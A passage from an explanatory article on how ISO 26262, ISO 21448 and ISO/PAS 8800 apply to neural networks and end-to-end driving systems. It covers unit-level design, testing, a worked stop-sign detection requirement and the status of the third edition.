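
Salay and colleagues argue that an end-to-end network has no unit level. A researcher might find a group of neurons that behaves like a lane detector, but nobody designed it as a component, and retraining on slightly different data could rearrange it. The network's layers are an architecture only in a loose sense, since the same layers could learn a different task. Part 6 also calls for components of limited size, each with a coherent purpose, and a single component that does everything meets neither criterion. In some cases, end-to-end training also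 needs exponentially more data than a programmed architecture with learned parts. Salay and colleagues therefore recommended that ISO 26262 allow learning only inside components.

Testing is also harder with an end-to-end network. With a separate pedestrian detector, a tester can compare its boxes with labels and derive a limit on missed detections from the braking distance. An end-to-end network may have no "pedestrian" output to which that limit could apply, so the tester has to judge the steering and braking instead, and several responses to the same scene may be acceptable. A safety envelope, however, may suit an end-to-end network better than it suits a detector, because a program can check driving commands against fixed limits. The envelope must not depend on the same network to find obstacles.

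These designs are no longer confined to research. Tesla has described its driver assistance software as end-to-end since 2024. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which summarises a draft document for UN vehicle regulation, lists end-to-end systems alongside perception, planning and motion control as uses of AI in driving. The list is evidence that regulators are interested in these systems, but not of their market share, which is hard to establish because "end-to-end" covers different designs. SparseDrive, for instance, trains perception and planning together but still produces boxes that a tester can score. A developer can verify the boxes much like a separate detector's, though retraining to improve planning may also change them.

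### ISO/PAS 8800 and the third edition

Part 6 covers malfunctioning behaviour and explicitly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. When an intact neural network misses a pedestrian in fog, the failure is arguably one of nominal performance, which ISO 21448 covers.

ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's December 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, connects the two standards. According to the August 2024 draft of *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the specification tailors or extends Parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262 to address malfunctions, and extends ISO 21448 to address AI that performs inadequately. One annex adapts the 2018 edition of Part 6 to machine learning, and another covers how to identify software units in systems based on neural networks. Both annexes are informative, meaning they offer guidance that developers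 aren't required to follow.

The draft doesn't include new method tables. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on the process or the product. For each project, developers instead build an argument that the AI is safe enough. The published specification focuses on machine learning but, according to ISO, doesn't cover particular methods such as deep neural networks in detail.

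Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for the British standards body BSI. The analysis starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and accounts for braking distance and the number of frames the car needs to recognise a sign. The resulting requirement is that the network detect stop signs in the correct place in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. If the network doesn't fully meet a requirement, the developer must also report this to the designers of the surrounding system, who can then add protection. ISO 26262 still applies to random hardware faults and conventional systematic faults.

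This links hazard to measurement more clearly than Part 6 does for a learned component. But the 95% limit is an average over frames. If every sign is visible for the same number of frames, a network can completely miss one sign in 20 and still comply, so the developer would also need a limit on completely missed signs.

The third edition of ISO 26262 is still being developed, so the 2018 edition of Part 6 remains current. ISO confirmed that edition in 2024 but has marked it for revision. DIN's *Road vehicles* (2024), a project page of the German standards body, dates the start of the revision to October 2024 and lists the new text as a working draft. Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as configuration management and verification, is at the ballot stage. A 12-week vote on its draft began on 14 October 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026).

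In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the safety company UL predicted that the third edition would tailor Part 6 to machine learning and extend Annex C to the configuration of learned components. Annex C covers configurable software in the 2018 edition. UL expected the third edition in 2027. If the new text treats weights as configuration data, car makers will face the question of what makes the value of a single weight correct. Aviation engineers disagree on the same question about parameter data. UL's prediction dates from the start of the preparatory work, so the final text may differ.

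More detailed rules for neural networks may come from a separate series. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, an ISO proposal registered in March 2026, would set general requirements for AI in vehicles and leave requirements for specific methods, such as machine learning, to later parts.
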